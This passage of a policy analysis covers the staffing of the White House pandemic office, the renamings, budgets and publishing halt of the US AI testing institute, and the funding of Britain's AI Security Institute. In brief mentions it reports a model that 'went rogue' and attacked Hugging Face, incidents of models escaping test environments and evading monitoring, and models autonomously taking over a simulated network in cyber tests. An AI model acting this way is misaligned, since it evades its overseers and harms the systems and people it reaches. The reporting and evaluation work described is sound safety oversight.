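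But Panjabi was praising an arrangement in which Parker had the job, and Parker left four months later. After that, the argument depended on three councils whose staffs cover many other subjects, so several bodies again each owned part of the hazard. After Brenner's appointment, a former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office as "an army of one". Another said, more specifically, that agencies sometimes cannot settle disputes among themselves and somebody has to break the tie. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council was still urging Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

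Trump himself makes a different argument, that the country can mobilise when it has to. Operation Warp Speed, his first administration's program for COVID-19 vaccines, partly supports this, because the government set it up in the spring of 2020 and had authorised vaccines by December. It worked so fast partly because scientists had already spent years on the underlying technology. Mobilising also takes time, and delay does the most harm in the early weeks of an outbreak.

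### Evidence from the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, after the office emptied, the United States had its worst measles outbreak in three decades. A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship followed in April 2026, then an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo that by July was on course to be the largest on record. A parasite on lettuce also made thousands of Americans ill with cyclosporiasis. The CDC counted 15,716 confirmed cases from 1 May onwards, according to the American Hospital Association, though that total includes infections from other sources. In November 2026 the United States lost its measles elimination status, according to Heckman (2026) in *CDC looks to bolster employee morale after U.S. loses measles elimination status*.

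Most of this evidence does not show that the office's absence caused the outbreaks. The measles outbreak began in Texas in January 2025, when the old staff were only just leaving, and measles spreads where too few people are vaccinated, which a small coordinating staff could not have changed in months. Food regulators are responsible for the safety of lettuce, and the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks began outside the United States. FABBS's *HELP Committee Hears From Nominated CDC and HHS Leadership* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate health committee, attributed the outbreaks to Kennedy's dismissal of the CDC's director at a hearing in July 2026. That dismissal came in August 2025, after most of the year's measles cases.

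Evidence about coordination is more useful, because that was the office's job. In March 2025 a source told Goodman that agencies were still meeting on bird flu about twice a month, down from weekly in January, and the health department had given no public briefing on the virus since Trump took office. In 2025 Trump also ordered a halt to gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to write new rules. More than a year later, the rules had not appeared. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on these questions kept changing. This is the clearest case of harm, though not a conclusive one, since the president himself wanted the rules and his staff did not deliver them. The science office had the task, and it might have missed its deadlines even if the pandemic office had been fully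 staffed.

After a year of relying on the councils, the administration put Brenner in the office "to assist with the White House's response to the multiple ongoing outbreaks". That decision is somewhat at odds with the claim that the councils had the work covered. It also gives a rough idea of the mobilising Trump had in mind, since Brenner arrived alone, about three months after the hantavirus outbreak began.

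Even a fully staffed office might have acted differently under Trump than it did under Biden. By early 2025, a leading aim of the bird flu response was to lower egg prices, and the agriculture department had announced a $1 billion plan to do so. A director serving under Trump would presumably have coordinated that plan. The outgoing staff passed the playbook to the NSC, and one former official thought the new team had looked at it but could not say whether anyone was following it.

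### Why nobody could enforce the law

Murray correctly said in March 2025 that Trump could not legally disband the office. He did not try to, but he left a post vacant and let temporary staff assignments expire. It is hard to identify anyone with a legal right to challenge either action.

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that a ruling could repair. The office's career staff returned to their old jobs at their old pay, so they would have trouble showing an injury. The office made no grants, so no university or clinic lost one. AmeriCorps, by contrast, had grant recipients who could show a judge an obvious loss. A patient would have to prove that an office with a staff of 20 would have stopped a particular infection. Individual members of Congress would also struggle, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that legislators generally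 cannot sue merely because the executive has weakened their institution's power. A company that wanted the industry liaison might have come closest, but it would have to show that the liaison duty had been triggered, and that duty belongs to the director, a post no one holds.

Anyone who got past that stage would still lack a remedy. Courts can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court ruled that the president is not an agency under the law that allows such suits. Judges are also very reluctant to give a president direct orders. The office had no appropriation of its own for the president to withhold, so the usual argument about impoundment was unavailable.

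That left Congress, but Burr, the bill's Republican author, had retired within days of its becoming law, and from January 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers. Murray had met Friedrichs regularly, and she objected in public when the work moved to the NSC, where officials answer to the president and seldom to committees. FABBS describes a July 2026 hearing at which the Senate health committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, pressed the nominee for the health department's emergency post to explain past remarks about vaccines and the CDC. He could do so because that post needs the Senate's consent. Brenner took over the pandemic office that month without a hearing. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and could hold hearings on the office or try to give it a budget line, but a new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

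Outsiders can, however, sue under the Freedom of Information Act if an agency refuses their request for records, without showing any other harm. On 16 July 2026 American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that litigates for government records, sent requests to the office and the health department. It asked for the pandemic plans and biological incident playbook now in use, and for records of any interagency meetings the office had convened. It also requested Brenner's messages about emerging diseases, the ethics and personnel files on her appointment, and her correspondence with the White House as Kennedy's counsellor. These records might at least show whether the government is working from a plan, and whose plan it is.

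Even a request under the Freedom of Information Act may be refused. Courts have held that the act does not cover White House bodies that only advise the president, and the statute that created the office describes giving advice as the director's "primary function", so the administration has an argument for refusing. The office's duty to coordinate departments supports the case for coverage, and the office was open to requests under Biden. In 2025, however, the playbook and much of the work moved to the NSC, which is not open to requests.

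## A mission that can be rewritten: the US AI institute

The US AI institute has had nearly the opposite history to the White House pandemic office, which kept its legal mandate but lost its staff. Congress has never passed a law that creates the institute or defines its job, yet in late 2026 it still had staff, about $10 million a year and supporters in both parties. In its first three years, the executive branch renamed it twice, rewrote its mission and left it without a permanent director.

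### An office created by announcement

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order gave NIST many tasks, such as writing guidance on how to test powerful models, and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, set up the institute to do much of that work. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the institute lost most of its assignments but stayed open, because the order had not created it and the commerce secretary can organise the department's offices without one. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by departmental order close less often than those created by executive order. Their ability to survive the revocation of a presidential order may be part of the reason.

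A commerce secretary created the institute by announcement, so a later secretary could change it the same way. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, took "Safety" out of its name and issued a new mission. He accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's third name reflects the president's choice of words. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in early October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

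### Three names, two missions

The 2025 renaming changed the institute's mission far more than the later one did. The mission that NIST now publishes for CAISSI is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term doesn't limit the institute to future systems, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

| | November 2023 | June 2025, and again in autumn 2026 |
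|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially by evaluating the most advanced models | Act as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Emerging risks and harms already known | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Security, through guidelines and voluntary industry standards |
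| Rival countries' AI | No specific task | Check it for backdoors and foreign influence, and track international competition |
| Other governments | Cooperate with allies, including Britain's new institute | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Lutnick kept the institute's method of voluntary testing and guidelines but dropped its broad concern with safety and its work on authenticating AI-generated content. He added the study of Chinese and other foreign systems, and a duty to resist foreign regulation, which is an unusual task for a body that measures a hazard.

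The practical change was smaller than it looks in the table. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and those tests already focused on biology, cyberattacks and software. If the institute had kept "Safety" in its name, it would probably have spent much of 2025 on the same subjects.

The word "demonstrable" matters more for an office meant to own a neglected hazard, because such hazards are often hard to demonstrate before they do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. After that it was hard to call loss of control speculative, but the mission NIST published that autumn still did not list it among its examples.

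The institute also takes tasks from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the plan's recommendations do not legally bind agencies. So the tasks are as easy to change as the mission.

### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

Published figures for the institute's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million, and all of them are defensible.

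The $10 million comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation. According to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, the statement called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for the institute. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the institute and still followed the instruction.

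NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the $11 million as the institute's existing base. NIST does not explain the extra million, but its AI programs received $56 million in 2026, $1 million above the minimum, so the institute may have received the difference. IFP arrives at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that NIST is spreading over 2025 and 2026. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. It is temporary and was for a narrower purpose than the institute's mission.

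Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. At 3 percent inflation, the third year's money bought about 6 percent less than the first year's. But a Republican Congress kept funding a body that a Democratic administration had founded, which is better evidence of stability than three years of level funding under its founders would have been. The evidence is still weak, because AI was in the news throughout those years and the new administration had already claimed the institute as its own by renaming it.

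The president's request for 2027 would more than double the budget. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented at a briefing in June. The totals leave out earmarks, sums that members of Congress direct to particular local projects.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | House committee's 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | 11.0 | 28.0 | No separate figure |
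| NIST's laboratory programs, including the institute | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST in total | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

Under the request, NIST's total funding would fall by 28 percent, or by more than half if the comparison includes earmarks. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their money, and a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers would end. Excluding the institute, NIST's laboratory programs would lose about 16 percent. The institute's work was the only NIST program that the request proposed to expand, which gives other NIST managers reason to resent it.

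NIST's formal submission gives the institute's 2027 figure as $27 million. The June briefing counts an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work as part of the institute's increase, which seems to explain why its figure is $1 million higher.

Of the $16 million increase in the submission, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of new American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 jobs, the best paid earning $169,279. IFP thinks senior researchers would need more than $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It estimates that a minimal version of the institute would cost $26 million a year and one that carried out all its tasks $84 million. IFP campaigns for a bigger institute, so its estimates may be too high. But they are based on staffing at comparable bodies, and the UK institute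 already spends about eight times as much as the American one.

Congress had not enacted NIST's 2027 funding by mid-November. The House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president requested, so the institute could get its $28 million only if other laboratory work lost even more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Under stopgap funding, the institute would stay near its old level and could not normally begin the expansion.

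### Two directors and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the institute and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over (Mullick, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, 2026). In November the institute still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was running both it and the parent agency. Like the pandemic office's director, the institute's head does not need Senate confirmation, so the post can stay vacant indefinitely.

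That spring and summer the institute also had trouble over what it was allowed to make public. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. Those bodies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the institute.

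The clearest public account of both events is a letter that Senator Ted Budd sent to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd, a Republican, wrote that he agreed with the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, but he objected to reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had warned companies away from unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

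The order on classified testing was consistent with the institute's written mission, because Lutnick's text had put it in charge only of "unclassified" evaluations. But the order conflicted with the budget request, which asked for more money partly so that the institute could test models for cybersecurity threats and included two senior specialists in cyber offence among the 34 posts. According to IFP, the government was caught unprepared in the spring by Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks by themselves. IFP says the Treasury and the Federal Reserve hurriedly called in bank chiefs, and the cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after it came out. The administration then gave the classified work to bodies with secure facilities and direct responsibility for banks and infrastructure, which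 is a reasonable choice on its merits.

Secrecy also has a reasonable defence, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, though this applies to some findings more than others. The halt seems to have been incomplete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The institute may have been allowed to keep publishing about Chinese models, or the order may have taken effect later than the press thought. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the institute as no longer publishing its research.

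The halt also undermined the case for a larger budget. NIST had offered Congress a single measure of performance for the extra money, the number of published reports on frontier models. It promised eight in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029, compared with four or five a year without the increase. Secret testing may serve the government just as well, but legislators outside the intelligence committees would have little way to judge whether it does.

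Some work with industry has continued. In October Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the institute.

### Closer to the White House

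Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official quoted in the story blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

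Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons. The order of events gives them some support. The Information's account suggests that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April. The first director was removed at about that time, and the reported halt to publishing and Fall's resignation followed. Budd addressed his letter to the same two men in June, which suggests that he already thought they were in charge. None of this shows that either of them ordered the halt or removed the director.

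An informal arrangement is also hard for outsiders to contest. When NIST wanted to reorganise its semiconductor offices in April 2026, it notified the appropriations committees. When officials are simply asked to start reporting to someone else, the committees get no such notice and legislators have no order to quote.

Others argue, plausibly, that being near the president would make the institute more prominent and might bring it more money. Small offices often lose out inside their host agency before anyone outside sees a figure. Kratsios, who told a House committee in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", could press that point with the White House budget office much more easily than NIST's managers could. But his remark came before the planned move, and the 2027 request for more money went through the ordinary NIST process. The 2028 request, due early in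 2027, will be the first drawn up since the move.

The pandemic office shows another problem with the optimistic reading. Staff on loan to the White House tend to leave when the president or the president's interests change. If the institute's leaders become White House staff while its money and testers stay at NIST, its next crisis could leave it with money but nobody with the authority to direct it.

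### Support from the companies it tests

OpenAI, whose models the institute has evaluated, asked policymakers in 2026 to give the institute more money and backing. Few testing offices have such support from the firms they test. In April, 26 organisations wrote to the House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group that published the letter, signed alongside universities, AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software industry association. None of the largest developers signed under its own name, and OpenAI is the only company under test known to have lobbied for the budget this year.

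On 13 October, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the White House to ensure that the institute had the money and experts to keep up with frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee made their letter public in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The senators cited tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things.

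AI companies have several likely reasons to want the institute better funded. Government specialists know things about weapons that a company's own staff may not, so the institute's tests can find flaws cheaply. Its reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models help American sellers. A respected federal institute also gives companies an argument against differing state rules. And the institute cannot stop a release, so supporting it carries little risk. This pattern of support comes close to Wilson's client politics.

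Support from companies should protect the institute from abolition, and may help explain why a hostile administration renamed it instead of closing it. That support has done less to help the institute grow, since the budget did not rise in three years. It also did not visibly help either director keep the job or prevent the halt to publishing. Companies may not mind the halt much, because unpublished evaluations cannot embarrass them.

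The institute cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. This puts pressure on what the institute studies and what it is willing to say. In 2024 the institute published tests of American models. Both of the reports that Budd's letter cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, are about DeepSeek, so the recent public record leans towards companies without political allies in Washington. Capture by American developers could explain this, but a simpler explanation is Lutnick's mission for the institute, which includes studying Chinese systems. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if the institute found a serious problem with a leading American model and had to decide whether to tell the public.

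### Bills to put the institute into law

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, to give the institute a legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, although the bill's amendment to the table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

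The bill is firmer than the pandemic law in one respect, because it would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. But it sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves, which was the institute's problem in 2026. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, so the institute could have access to the White House without moving there. The institute could run both classified and unclassified evaluations.

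Other provisions would leave the institute about as weak as it is now, or weaker:

- The director "may" publish evaluations, so an order to stop publishing would remain lawful.
- The institute could not release information that a company had supplied unless the company agreed, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the related activity.
- The director would have no power to regulate or enforce anything.
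- The secretary could hire only 15 experts under the special pay rules, which would allow salaries up to the vice president's.
- The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

The $20 million would be less than the president has requested for 2027. The bill only authorizes the money, so Congress could appropriate more, but House members can object to spending above the authorized amount, and opponents of a larger institute could cite the figure. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew what the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million, but the committee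 approved the $20 million.

Obernolte also tried a larger bargain. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which he wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, included a section on the institute in a title on governing frontier AI and would have overridden many state AI laws. That trade gives the companies a stronger reason to support the institute's legal status, and gives people who rely on state laws a reason to oppose it.

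By early December three other proposals went further, according to the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Neither these three proposals nor Obernolte's bill had become law by 4 December 2026. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

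These proposals fit badly with Obernolte's bill, which would forbid governments from using what a company told the institute to regulate that company. A separate regulator could not act on the institute's best evidence unless it collected that evidence again itself. If Congress created a regulator, it might merge the institute into it, much as the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced several narcotics agencies. That would be the first real test of the companies' support, because they would be seeking funding for an office that could stop them from selling a product.

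## A multi-year settlement: the UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts

Britain and the United States announced their AI institutes within a day of each other in November 2023, and neither country passed a law to create one. The institutes differ mainly in how they are funded. Congress sets the American institute's budget each year, whereas in June 2025 the British government promised its institute £240 million for the four years from April 2026.

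### Three prime ministers and two parties

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in spring 2023 with an initial £100 million. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The promise had no legal force, and Sunak lost the general election eight months later.

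Labour kept the institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, set up a team in it to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Four months later Howard Lutnick changed the American institute's mission more than Kyle had changed the British one's. The British institute's researchers continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems.

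A bigger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which hosted the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reports that AI policy was split among departments. The business department took AI adoption and the culture department took a unit that builds AI tools for government, so it was unclear how much the AI minister would oversee. One consultant who works with the government did not expect to get anything done before September or October. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

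The institute has survived a change of party, two changes of prime minister and the loss of its host in under three years. Like its American counterpart, it has moved closer to the head of government. But Burnham's government announced the move in a fact sheet, while the White House reportedly asked American officials to change their reporting lines informally.

### What £240 million buys

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their capital budgets until 2029–30. DSIT counted research as capital spending, which is probably why the institute's funding runs to 2029–30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million came from £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme aimed mostly at spreading the use of AI.

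DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. The table shows them alongside two calculations that assume 2 percent inflation, the Bank of England's target. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Worth in 2025–26 prices | Needed to match 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
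| 2028–29 | 60 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 55.4 | 71.4 |

The budget first falls by £6 million, or 9 percent. It then stays level in cash while prices rise, so by 2029–30 the £60 million would buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025–26, a real-terms cut of 16 percent. At 3 percent inflation the cut would be 19 percent. Over the four years the institute would receive about £37 million less than it needed to maintain its 2025–26 budget in real terms.

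In a footnote, DSIT explained the figure as "planned activity to maintain current operations". A 9 percent cut seems inconsistent with that, unless the 2025–26 budget included one-off costs. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes were due to get less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT said it would look for chances to add more.

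So the settlement was predictable but not stable, because its real value would fall every year. Even so, the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomes the greater security and ability to plan that come with the first multi-year budget since 2022. An institute that knows its budget three years ahead can hire people for long projects and sign contracts for computing power. Not knowing can be expensive, as it was for NASA's asteroid telescope, whose suppliers had to renegotiate after a bad year.

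The plan to hold the institute's budget flat lasted only a year. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, equal to half the four-year settlement. If the new money covers the three years from April 2027, the budget will rise to £100 million a year, and in 2029–30 it will be about 40 percent higher in real terms than in 2025–26. If the money is spread over five years, the budget will be £84 million a year, and the real increase by 2029–30 will be about 18 percent.

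The increase followed months of alarm. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put pressure on governments to act. Even with a multi-year settlement, the British institute's funding grew as Downs would have expected, at a moment of public concern. Some of the money will pay for extra work, because the Treasury wants the institute to develop technical standards as well as test models.

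*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, about a sixth of which is for the institute. The Treasury also announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will work on subjects close to those the institute already studies, and will probably compete with it for money at the next spending review.

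### Staff, pay and output

By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its advertisements for technical jobs that year offered between £65,000 and £145,000, and the higher salaries included a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. At October 2026 exchange rates the top figure is about $195,000, which is well above the top salary NIST planned for its new posts but still less than the AI companies pay.

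Turnover is easiest to trace among senior staff. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and the Cabinet Office announced two advisory roles for her in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Losing its senior technologist during a reorganisation was a setback for the institute, but it still had leaders. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

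In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and producing its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Several national institutes and independent testers, some of them American, run their evaluations on Inspect, a free software framework the institute develops.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can have a model attempt attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, and the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. A well-defended company would be a harder target, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error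 gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute was publishing detailed findings about leading American models when its American counterpart had reportedly stopped doing so.

That result also shows the weakness of a budget meant to maintain current operations. Before April 2026, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, the institute could no longer use its hardest network to tell the two strongest models apart. Running such a test costs little, but designing a harder one takes scarce specialists, who now have to do it more often.

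The number of models worth testing is growing too. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. One advantage for testers is that no developer can refuse them access to these models.

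### Seventeen days without new models

A spending review cannot guarantee the institute access to closed models. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Its funding and staffing stayed the same throughout, but it had no legal power to insist on access.

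The episode was short, and the institute could continue its research and keep working with the models it already had. But it showed that a foreign government can interrupt the institute's most distinctive work with a request to a few companies. On 12 October, just after access came back, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offered to help developers agree on good practice and said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute has an obvious reason to say this, because it needs the companies' goodwill.

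Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on testing before release and should support British firms that check AI systems for customers, help write the requirements for government contracts, and develop ways to verify what AI agents do. This would need a political decision to widen the institute's job. It would also give the institute domestic allies, because by the paper's figures that industry already employs 12,500 people in Britain. However, such work is further from the hazard the institute was founded to address. Other bodies can certify suppliers, but few can test whether an unreleased model can break into networks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff.

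### What a later government could undo

A minister could close the institute by announcement, since no Act of Parliament requires it to exist. Burnham abolished a department without a new Act. He kept the institute, but a prime minister with other priorities could split it up or merge it into the Cabinet Office's general AI work just as quickly.

Parliament would have little chance to object to a cut in the institute's budget. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* shows that MPs vote on a few very large totals, including £14.5 billion for capital spending. The institute's £66 million was less than 0.5% of that. DSIT reported its AI spending under a heading shared with broadband, broadcasting and other digital programmes. The institute's budget appears only as a row in a published planning table that MPs do not vote on, whereas planetary defence has its own line in NASA's budget.

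The department could also move money during the year. In the same document, the capital budget for corporate and running costs fell 82 percent between the first estimate and the revised one, mainly because officials finished allocating the money after Parliament had approved it. DSIT called its four-year figures "a guide" and kept the right to take money from work that was not producing results. The Cabinet Office, which inherited the institute, did not write that plan and may be less committed to it.

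Ministers could also reopen the settlement as a whole. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next spending review for 2027, when they could revise the institute's funding for later years. The chancellor added £120 million between reviews in October, and another chancellor could withdraw it in the same way, without waiting for a review.

A sudden cut is politically unlikely for now. Both main parties have a stake in the institute, and Greasley and Hanretty found that British public bodies were not much more likely to close under governments politically distant from the ones that created them. The prime minister also listens to the institute. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he read from their letter to a committee of senior MPs. In the passage he read, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warned that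 companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Few offices of its size get that kind of attention, which depends on who is prime minister.

### The bill that has not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later, the government had not introduced such a bill.

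Ministers have delayed partly because they have wanted American investment and have been wary of moving ahead of Washington. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September, but in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle that the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), wants other nations to adopt. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027, and that this is to come before any domestic law.

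There is a case for that order, because most of the companies are American and a British law alone would reach them only through their sales in Britain. But it also means the institute will probably go through the 2027 spending review without a statute and still dependent on goodwill.

### Other countries' institutes

Several other governments followed Britain and the United States, mostly on a smaller scale. The figures below date mainly from the institutes' first years.

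| | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (November 2024) | The federal industry department | No law of its own | C$50 million over five years, partly for outside researchers |
| Japan (February 2024) | The government's information technology agency | No law of its own | About 30 people, many on loan |
| South Korea (November 2024) | A state electronics research institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run an institute | About 30 people planned |
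| Singapore (May 2024) | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | No law of its own | S$50 million for the centre, granted in 2022 |
| European Union (2024) | The European Commission's digital department | A Commission decision, with powers from the EU's AI Act | €46.5 million to start; more than 125 people by 2025 |

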